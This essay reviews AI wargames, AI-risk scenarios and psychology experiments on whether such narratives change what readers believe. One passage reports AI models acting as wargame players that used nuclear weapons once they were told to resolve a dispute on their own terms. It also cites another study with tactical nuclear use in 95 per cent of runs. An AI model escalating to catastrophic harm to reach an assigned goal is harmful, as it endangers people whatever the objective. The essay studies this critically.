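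RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that exploits American anger over AI and job losses, then turns to physical attacks. The players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence quickly enough to respond.

RAND built the uncertainty into Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise, so the most useful result is that players looked for responses that did not depend on resolving it.

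#### Missing plans

The most common finding is that players wanted plans and abilities they believed the government lacked. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. The players' highest priority was better monitoring and early warning of biological threats. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) draws on 26 games. In nearly every one, players warned that AI could eliminate jobs much faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond.

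European officials had similar difficulties. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI company's model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded that company. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the company's own account of the risks.

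RAND has also published two broader reports, one based on 26 games across five scenarios and the other on 17 games that were held in Europe or used European scenarios. Both list further plans and abilities that players thought necessary. Some of the reports cover the same scenarios over overlapping periods, so adding up their totals could count the same game twice.

RAND's method makes this finding likely. The exercises are designed to bring out missing capabilities and plans. Players will nearly always think of some, and notetakers record each one. For the report on economic effects, an internal AI tool also combined the notes before the researchers reviewed the result, which adds another step of interpretation between what players said and what readers learn.

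Even so, this is the easiest of RAND's findings to check, because an official can find out whether a plan exists. If players say the government has no way to shut down hijacked delivery robots, somebody can ask the responsible agencies. If the players are right, the gap exists even if the scenario never happens.

### What an experiment would add

To find out whether a pattern came from the world, the players or the rules, researchers need the kind of experimental wargame that Goldblum and Reddie recommend. It is run many times and includes a comparison group that plays without the condition being studied.

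No team delayed deployment, perhaps because each had its own conditions for victory. A researcher could test this explanation by recruiting 40 groups and randomly assigning 20 to the usual rules and 20 to a version in which all the teams win or lose together, with everything else the same. Without random assignment, cautious players might choose the cooperative version, and the researcher would mistake their caution for an effect of the rules.

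Suppose that no group delays under the usual rules and five do under the new ones. If the rules made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 5 per cent of the time. With three groups in each version, even the most extreme result, with all three delaying in one version and none in the other, would occur by chance 10 per cent of the time. A handful of sessions can't settle the question unless researchers accept a high risk of error.

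Such a study would take a lot of time. Forty games of four hours each come to 160 hours of play, and the 43 games took almost 200 hours over nearly four years. The study would also show only how the rule affects players, and real leaders, who face real consequences, might respond differently.

A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, argues that most wargames described as experimental fall short because their designers run too few games, leave too many conditions uncontrolled and don't work out whether chance could explain the results. It also warns that games make people much more eager to act than they would be in reality. Intelligence Rising may have this problem, since every team takes two policy actions each turn.

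The writers describe their own small test with AI models as the players. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations. The writers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. Finally, the writers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

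The weapons changed Red's options, but the escalation came only after the writers changed its objective. A reader who saw only the last version might have concluded that AI models are inclined to start nuclear wars. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of its simulations. Payne's study gave the players goals and a menu of moves, whereas players in the new test could take any action they described. The writers say they do not know which difference mattered, and that a few runs of each version cannot separate the effect of the objective from the models' own tendencies.

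The test is therefore only an illustration, but in human games too, a rule that defines winning can matter more than the weapons or technologies players have. The victory conditions in Intelligence Rising are such a rule, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of games played with and without them.

AI players would make such comparisons easier, since researchers could run hundreds of games in hours. But every copy of a model has the same biases, so repeating the game would make the results more precise without correcting those biases. Researchers would learn a great deal about that model from a thousand games, but much less about how a president would behave.

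### What a single game can establish

Few organisations have the resources to run 40 groups, but one believable session is enough to show that a plan can fail in a certain way. Estimating how often it would fail takes many sessions. Smith and colleagues defend RAND's games on similar grounds, arguing that gaming is useful when researchers do not yet know which factors matter in a problem or how those factors are related.

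In Robot Insurgency, for example, players wanted to shut down the hijacked vehicles and robots. They then realised that they didn't know which machines they could switch off separately, that many might come from foreign manufacturers, and that the government would need the companies' help. Some suggested building a physical off switch into every machine, but in two of the sessions this raised worries about security and civil rights. These problems don't depend on how likely a robot uprising is, because a government could also face them after an ordinary cyberattack.

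Some games of Intelligence Rising ended in a way that someone thinking only about technical safety might easily fail to foresee. A team took great care to make its AI safe, but the world still ended up at war because a rival state feared living under the values of whoever controlled the system. The facilitators suggest that states may need to guarantee each other's independence before anyone deploys such a system. Arms control experts can assess that idea without knowing how many of the 43 games ended this way.

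This defence has limits, because somebody still has to judge whether the session was believable, and a facilitator who allows an impossible move can produce a problem that doesn't exist in the real world. It is also hard to know whether a game has found anything new. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that experts on international relations would expect many, though not all, of the patterns they report. Organisers could easily check for novelty by asking a few such experts, before the game, to list the problems and options they foresee, then comparing those lists with what the players came up with.

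## How a story or a game could change what people believe

Games and stories can change what people believe, even when the game uncovers nothing new about the world or the story's events never happen. Psychologists have studied several ways this might happen, mostly with students as participants and with topics such as elections, floods and murders. Their experiments suggest what to look for in people who read AI scenarios or play AI games, but only studies of those people can show whether they are affected in the same ways.

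### Imagining an event

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who had imagined a Carter victory then rated it as more likely than did those who had imagined a Ford victory, though neither group had learned anything new about the campaign.

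His other experiment had a more mixed result. Another 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's overall record.

In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event. Explaining it made no further difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough on its own. He attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

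Imagining an event can affect what people do as well as what they believe. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers also asked some homeowners to imagine enjoying cable television and gave others ordinary information about it. Later, about 47 per cent of those who had imagined it subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of the others.

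The effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, a 1980s study reprinted in 2012, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented illness. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches, and others about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who struggled to imagine the illness thought they were less likely to catch it.

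Both results could apply to AI. AI 2027 describes a named company, a leaked memo and a committee that votes 6–4, all of which are easy to picture. A warning that humanity might "lose control" of AI offers almost nothing to picture, and a reader who tries and fails may conclude that losing control is unlikely. The reader hasn't learned anything in either case about how likely the event is.

### Added detail

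Adding events to a story usually makes it easier to picture and understand, but can never make it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people get this wrong. They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

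In July 1982 they also tested the forecasts of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. In a similar test, 245 students gave an average estimate of 2.2 per cent for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 per cent for such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

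Each person in these two tests saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a route to the crisis that the others had overlooked. If so, the others' estimate of 0.14 per cent was too low, and the added detail brought people closer to a sensible answer. An AI scenario could also either mislead readers or inform them. Readers who had never considered that China might steal a model's weights have good reason to change their estimate of how close the race will be, but those who had already allowed for theft do not.

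Critics of the Linda experiment argue that participants may have taken "probable" to mean something like "plausible". This probably explains some of the answers, but 56 per cent of participants still chose the feminist bank teller when Tversky and Kahneman asked which description they would bet on to win $10.

Rewording the question helped more on a different problem. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of participants gave the narrower group the higher figure. When they asked instead for the number of men in a sample of 100, the share fell to 25 per cent. It fell to 11 per cent when participants also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. The organiser of an AI exercise could use the same method and ask, "Of 100 futures that start like this one, in how many does China steal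 the model? In how many does it steal the model and catch up?"

### The probability of a whole path

Suppose that a scenario has ten steps, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. A reader may find every step convincing, but the chance of the whole path is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on the number of steps and on how likely each one is.

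| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

In the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecasters' answers to warn readers about futurists, and invited them to count the details their favourite futurist adds.

A critic can abuse the same arithmetic by dividing an event's history into 20 steps and giving each a modest chance, which makes almost any event look improbable. The critic may also forget that early steps can make later ones much more likely. For example, a company that has automated its coding and fears a close rival is more likely to automate the rest of its research than an average company today.

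The more important caution is that an improbable path can lead to a probable outcome. Suppose that the ten-step scenario ends with a company losing control of its AI, and that there are five other routes to the same result. Each has an 8 per cent chance, and no two of the six can happen together. The chance that the company loses control by one route or another is then

11 + (5 × 8) = 51 per cent.

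Each of the six stories will probably turn out false, but the outcome they share is more likely than not. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who use scenarios to estimate probabilities tend to favour an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps over an equally probable one that, like this one, can come about in many unlikely ways. For example, someone may expect a plan to succeed when it is just as likely to fail.

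Showing that the events of AI 2027 are improbable does not show that its ending is improbable, because other events could lead to the same ending. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this point when they say that the outcome of building superintelligence is easier to predict than the route. But having many possible routes does not by itself make an ending likely, because a hundred routes with a 0.01 per cent chance each add up to only 1 per cent. Anyone who argues that the ending is likely also has to defend the probabilities they give to the routes.

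Tversky and Kahneman thought that a scenario could stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible or help to set limits on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

### Absorption in a story

A reader who is caught up in a story may not stop to argue with it. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) called this state "transportation", meaning that a reader's attention, mental images and feelings all centre on the story. They measured it with 15 questions, including one about whether the reader's mind had wandered.

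In three of Green and Brock's four experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Afterwards, the more absorbed readers tended to hold beliefs that fitted the story, for instance that stabbings are common or that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Some of these differences were too small to be reliable in a single experiment, but they held when the researchers combined all three.

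In one of the experiments, the 69 student readers were also asked to go back and circle any "false notes", or parts that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. The more absorbed half circled about 4 on average, and the less absorbed half between 10 and 11. Absorption may have made readers less critical, or noticing more faults may have made it harder for them to become absorbed. The experiment was too small to test whether finding fewer faults accounted for the difference in beliefs.

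The last experiment, with 258 students, is better evidence of cause and effect because Green and Brock changed how absorbed people were. They used a gentler story, about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on the ice and do not harm each other. Some students read it normally. Others had to look for words that would be too hard for someone reading at the level of a nine- or ten-year-old, which made them less absorbed. A comparison group did not read it at all. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with beliefs about loyalty and friendship that fitted the story was:

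- 4.86 among students who read it normally
- 4.65 among those who looked for hard words
- 4.50 among those who had not read it.

The distraction removed more than half of the story's effect. That effect was modest to begin with. The gap of 0.21 between the two groups of readers is about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). The distracted students also remembered slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock adjusted for this with a short recall test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, but it was significant when they used another measure of comprehension.

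Green and Brock told some readers that the story was fact and others that it was fiction. The label made little difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed afterwards. In the earlier experiments many readers forgot which label they had seen, but the result was the same in the last one, where nearly all of them remembered. Labelling an AI story as a scenario may therefore reduce its influence on readers' beliefs less than its author hopes. The experiments compared fact with fiction, though, and readers may treat a claim about the future differently.

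A later meta-analysis by van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014) combined 132 results from 76 published and unpublished articles on absorption in stories. According to OnFiction (2014), a blog about the psychology of fiction, the meta-analysis's significant findings included links between absorption and both beliefs and critical thoughts. Green and Appel (2024) write that lower resistance to persuasion may follow from absorption.

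The link between absorption and belief is therefore fairly well established, but its cause is less certain, because people are often absorbed by stories they already agree with. Morgan, Movius and Cody found in 2009 that people who had agreed to donate their organs became more absorbed in television storylines about organ donation than people who had not. Green and Brock tested for this in an additional study of 50 students and found that earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became in "Murder at the Mall". AI risk may be closer to organ donation, since many readers of AI scenarios already have strong views about it. If the most absorbed readers of AI 2027 are also the most worried, that could be because worried people find it more absorbing.

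Some features of AI 2027 may make it harder for readers to become absorbed in the story. Readers have to leave the story to open the boxed notes or look for errors to claim the $100 reward. Those who do may be harder to persuade than those who read straight through, even though the notes are meant to support the story's claims.

### Arguing a role's case

Unlike readers, players of a game speak for somebody else. In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King published an experiment on whether this changes the speaker's own opinion. Male college students took turns giving a short talk from a prepared outline, as though they sincerely held its view, while others listened and read the same outline. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the view in the talk than the listeners' did.

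Janis and King suspected that improvising was the reason, and tested this in 1956 by having some students read a prepared speech aloud and others make up their own version after reading it. The students who improvised changed their opinions more. One explanation is that people who improvise choose the arguments they find most convincing and have little reason to distrust their own arguments.

In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues reported a much larger experiment, which 39 laboratories had run with nearly 5,000 students. Students who wrote an essay against their own view moved towards the position they had argued, compared with students who wrote on a neutral subject. Stressing that the essay was voluntary made no clear difference. According to the traditional theory, people change their minds to justify something they chose to do, so the choice should have mattered. The study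 supports the idea that arguing a case can shift opinions, but does not establish why.

A different kind of role-play relies on fear. In 1965 Janis and Leon Mann asked young women who smoked to act out a visit to a doctor who tells them they have lung cancer. Others only listened to a recording of such a session. The role-players later reported cutting down on smoking more than the listeners did. The study included only 26 women, and they reported their own smoking, so some may have said what they guessed the researchers hoped to hear.

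These two kinds of role-play could have opposite effects in an AI game. Acting out a disaster might make every player more worried about AI. Arguing a role's case should move players towards the views of whoever they represent, and many of those characters want to build AI quickly. Someone who spends four hours as the head of Alphabet's laboratory, explaining why the company must keep going, may leave with more sympathy for racing, while a player who argued for an inspection treaty may leave with less. The group's average view could then stay the same even though both players had changed their minds.

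Researchers could check for this by assigning roles at random and comparing players' views by role.

### Wider ranges and stronger confidence

Scenarios can also make people less certain. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who worked on scenario planning at Royal Dutch Shell, asked people for confidence ranges, meaning a low and a high figure that they expected the true value to fall between. Their ranges generally widened after they worked with several different scenarios. People usually give ranges that are too narrow, so a wider range is often an improvement.

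In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek seemed to find that people who read scenarios before making a forecast became more confident in it, even when the scenarios pointed to different outcomes.

The two results are compatible because someone can widen the range of a forecast and still feel more confident in it. Suppose a reader expects AI to automate coding between 2028 and 2033, then changes this to between 2027 and 2045 after reading five scenarios. Schoemaker's measure would show more uncertainty, because the range has grown from five years to 18. But the reader can now describe how an early or a late date might come about, so they may feel more confident that their forecast is good, and would say so if asked.

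The number of scenarios probably matters as well. Several scenarios with different outcomes remind readers of possibilities they had left out, while a single detailed one makes its outcome easier to picture. If so, CFG's five futures should widen the range of dates a reader considers plausible for the arrival of advanced AI more than AI 2027's single fast timeline does. Either could still make readers feel better informed than they are.

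### Three changes worth measuring separately

An exercise could therefore make someone think disaster is more likely, make them more confident in their view, or help them better understand how events connect. Organisers cannot tell which of these effects it had if they ask only whether participants now take AI risk more seriously.

A change in a reader's estimate of the chance that a company will lose control of its AI by 2035 from 5 to 15 per cent, for example, is an improvement only if 5 per cent was too low. People disagree about whether it was, because they disagree about how large the risk is.

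More confidence improves a forecast only if the person has learned something that justifies it. Someone who narrows a range from 2028–2045 to 2029–2032 because of one gripping story has probably made their forecast worse.

Understanding how events connect is useful whatever the truth about AI risk. For example, a reader can explain that a stolen model matters because it brings a rival closer, which makes a pause harder to agree on. They can also see that better security at AI companies makes this route less likely but does not make an accident inside a company less likely. A sceptic and a pessimist can both learn this without their views on AI risk getting any closer. The connections have to be real, though, and a story can also teach false ones.

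Organisers can test part of this understanding without knowing the future. They could ask participants for the chance that China steals a leading model, the chance that the race becomes close if it does, and the chance that both happen. Someone who answers 50 and 60 per cent to the first two should answer 30 per cent to the third. If they answer 45 per cent, the story has probably made the combination seem more likely than their other answers imply. Organisers could then give participants a new fact, such as a treaty or a failed theft, and see whether they revise the estimates it should affect and no others.

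## Whether AI narratives change their readers and listeners

Nobody appears to have published a randomized experiment comparing the views of people who read AI 2027 with those of people who read something else. Researchers have tested smaller pieces of material. The closest to a full scenario are an excerpt from a dramatic essay on the near future of AI, a short invented story and an imagined crisis. Other experiments used news articles, headlines, a date for the arrival of powerful AI, or only the phrase "killer robots". The longest exposure was an hour-long public event, which consisted of a talk and discussion rather than a story and had no comparison group.

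### The closest tests of a scenario

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each one of four short texts. One came from *Situational Awareness*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future. Two others were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction, was the baseline. The experts rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after reading their text, which took less than five minutes.

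Concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the experts reacted to Aschenbrenner's essay much as they did to the WIRED article. Field suggests that they hold firm worldviews, seeing AI as either a tool people can control or an agent they can't. That may be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly spread. Green and Brock's distracted readers differed from their other readers by about a third of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of that size between two groups with 80 per cent probability takes about 140 people in each. Surveying the same people before and after they read reduces the number needed, but probably not to 22.

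Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried, and suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of their scepticism. If so, reading about the subject should persuade them, but the texts that Field gave people had little effect. AI safety researchers may account for part of the correlation, because they made up 9 per cent of the sample and both know the terms and worry about the risk.

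Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, compared a story with arguments. A hundred people in the United States, 20 of them Wilson's friends and family, each read one of four texts and said how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. One text was a story about people gradually losing control of AI. The others were a summary of experts' worries, an explanation of how an AI system can take its goals too literally, and an analogy for superintelligence. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 3 ("much more concerned"), the story averaged 1.88 and the other texts scored between 1.24 and 1.52.

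A scenario writer would hope for this result, but if all four texts worked equally well, chance would still produce differences this large about 18 per cent of the time. People also spent longest on the story, about four minutes compared with one and a half to three for the others, so any advantage may have come from its length.

Wilson emphasises that 79 per cent of participants said they had become more concerned. However, Wilson asked them whether the text had changed their views, instead of asking for their views before and after they read it. They had three ways to answer "more concerned" and one to answer "less concerned", and nobody read an unrelated text for comparison. Someone who has just read a warning about AI can easily guess which answer the organiser hopes for. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, concludes that opinion is easy to change, but in this survey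 a polite answer would look the same as a real change of opinion.

In a still smaller pilot, 42 members of an online chat group for people interested in rationality and AI estimated the chances of four kinds of US–China cooperation over the next 100 years. About half, chosen at random, first imagined being a US president whose advisers said that China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and that China would soon give it control of the country's armed forces. They had to decide whether to order a military strike, and 38 per cent said they would.

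The people who had faced the crisis gave higher estimates for all four kinds of cooperation, by 5 to 9 percentage points, although a story about imminent war might be expected to have the opposite effect. They put the chance of a robust joint pause in AI development at 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the other group. They may have thought that a crisis would force the two governments to talk. The combined result is just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.04), but each group had only about 21 people, all from a community that already discusses AI a great deal, so the result only justifies running a larger experiment.

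### Whether an earlier date is more alarming

A close date, like the one in the title of AI 2027, might alarm readers more than a distant one. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested this on 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read a short passage in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each group's passage gave a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group read no timeline.

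According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's UC Merced paper, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read passages with different timelines, these readers were more concerned about technological unemployment than people who had read no passage, but the two groups' views on policy were the same.

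UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 passage significantly raised people's worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. This is possible, but a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in another don't show that the two groups differed from each other.

*AI labor politics* groups Menon and Zhang's result with other studies that found little political reaction to automation. It also cites research in which the spread of robots increased support for the far right, so living through automation may affect people more than reading that it is coming.

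A date in a passage is also a much weaker stimulus than a story that leads up to that date. AI 2027 gives readers a month-by-month account of how the year could unfold as it describes, which might make an early date more believable. Menon and Zhang's experiment does suggest that the date alone would have little effect.

### What a longer article can do

In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues tested a one-sentence message, shown with pictures, warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of the people who saw it, 55 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of those who saw no message.

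In May 2024 other researchers tested much longer texts on about 3,000 US adults, a sample that matched the population by age, gender, education, region and race. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, some read one of similar length on its risks, and a control group read only a definition. Everyone then rated the likely effect of AI on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive).

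The article on risks lowered the average rating by 0.80, and the article on benefits raised it by 0.40. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation, but only by 0.21 on another seven-point scale, and the article on benefits had no clear effect on that support.

These are substantial changes for a few minutes of reading, but some of the difference could come from how the researchers filtered participants. They removed anyone in the article groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the page, and could not apply this filter to the control group, which had no article. The article groups may therefore have contained more patient or interested people. The article on risks was about matters such as surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. The study shows that people's views of AI can change, but the risks in AI 2027 are of a different kind, and readers may find them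 harder to believe.

### Whether existential risk crowds out present harms

Some critics fear that AI scenarios will make people worry about extinction and pay less attention to harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in the United Kingdom. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey service, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

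Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Those increases are equivalent to about one person in four moving up by one point. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so some may have come to think that AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting that it would.

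The effects on immediate harms were inconsistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment clearly supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so about three tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the drop fell just short of significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

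This is good evidence that a brief exposure to existential risk does not make people dismiss present harms. But a person can give both a high rating, while a regulator with ten staff has to choose what they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Studying these institutional effects would require looking at budgets, hearings and hiring.

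### Science fiction and "killer robots"

People have watched stories about dangerous AI for decades. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have accused campaigners of exploiting this by calling the weapons "killer robots" to make the public think of the Terminator films. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe testing this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans.

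They varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked half the sample first about the popular science fiction films and series they had seen, and then about the weapons. The other half got the questions in the reverse order. Neither the phrase nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had earlier found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same whether or not the campaign's name included "killer robots".

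People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, particularly if the questions about films came first. The films may have made them more wary, or people who are wary of technology may enjoy such films more. The order of the questions was random, so the difference it made is better evidence of cause and effect. But that difference shows only that a reminder can bring out an attitude in people who know these stories well, not that the stories created it.

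Carpenter concludes that campaigners are channelling a fear the public already has, not creating it. The experiments support this only with regard to the effect of the label. They can't show what Americans would think of autonomous weapons if they had grown up without the films, because almost everyone in the control group has seen some of them too.

### An evening at Harvard

People at a public event on AI risk spend much longer with the subject than survey participants do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for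 another 13.

Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 of them.

The average estimate rose from 50.5 per cent before the event to 56.9 per cent afterwards. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median rose by 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range, from 40–60 to 60–80 per cent.

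The change depended on how much people said they had already heard or read about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

It makes sense that newcomers would change most, since they had heard fewer of the arguments before. The fall among experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. People surprised by the talk may have decided they had known only "a little" beforehand, which would make the link between inexperience and change look stronger than it was.

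People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who had known a little beforehand. People who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence as well. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and were not merely confused. It is a sign of updating, but a persuasive speaker could produce the same pattern whether or not the argument was sound.

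The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Some estimates might have risen simply because people spent an hour thinking about AI, or because they heard from a speaker who had made the subject his career. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more concern after a talk that argued for it, and that anonymous answers reduce this pressure without removing it. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in the result, although he and Kestin report that the experts did not move toward his view. Forty people answered only the first survey. If the least impressed were the most likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the reported average rise is too high.

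The Harvard audience was also unusual. Its median answer before Soares spoke was 50 per cent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent, although they were not told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. In the Harvard audience, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the talk had little room to change their priorities, and the figure rose only to 96 per cent.

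### Comparing the results

| Study | Design | Sample | Exposure | Effect | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Random assignment, with a baseline text | 111 AI experts, of whom 87 got past the reading | An excerpt from one of four texts | No significant change | Same survey |
| Wilson | Random assignment, no control group | 100 people in the US | A short story or one of three other texts | 79% said they were more concerned; no significant difference between texts | Same survey |
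| Crisis pilot | Random assignment, with a control group | 42 members of an online group | An imagined crisis and a decision | Estimates of cooperation 5 to 9 points higher | Same survey |
| Menon and Zhang | Random assignment, with a control group | 2,440 US adults | A passage with one of three dates | More concern with the three dates combined; no change in policy views | Same survey |
| Mock news articles | Random assignment, with a control group | About 3,000 US adults | About 400 words on benefits or risks | +0.40 or −0.80 on a seven-point scale | Same survey |
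| Hoes and Gilardi | Three experiments with random assignment and a control group | 10,800 people in the US and UK | Five headlines with short texts | +0.25 to +0.28 on a five-point scale for catastrophe; nothing consistent for present harms | Same survey |
| Young and Carpenter | Random wording and order of questions | 1,000 Americans | A phrase, or a reminder of films | None overall; more opposition among science fiction fans | Same survey |
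| Kestin and Soares | Before and after, no control group | 89 people at a book event | About an hour of talk and discussion | +6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 | End of the event |

There is no sign that the Harvard audience moved further than ordinary survey participants did, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. AI narratives appear to have a strong effect on people who choose to listen and hardly any on the general public, but part of this contrast comes from how the results are reported. The 6-point rise at Harvard is about 6 per cent of the scale. A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale, which is four points long, is also about 6 per cent, and the article on risks moved people by 13 per cent of its scale.

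The wording of the question probably explains another part of the difference. After three minutes of reading, 79 per cent of Wilson's participants said they had become more concerned, while only 33 per cent of the Harvard participants gave a higher estimate after an hour than they had before. People seem much more willing to say that something has affected them than to change their answer to the same question.

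The amount and subject of the material matter too. Readers can easily ignore a date or a label, but a 400-word article gives them several reasons to change their minds. People also seem to change their beliefs about AI more readily than their views on what the government should do about it, so experiments that mainly measure policy views will tend to find smaller effects than those that measure beliefs about risk.

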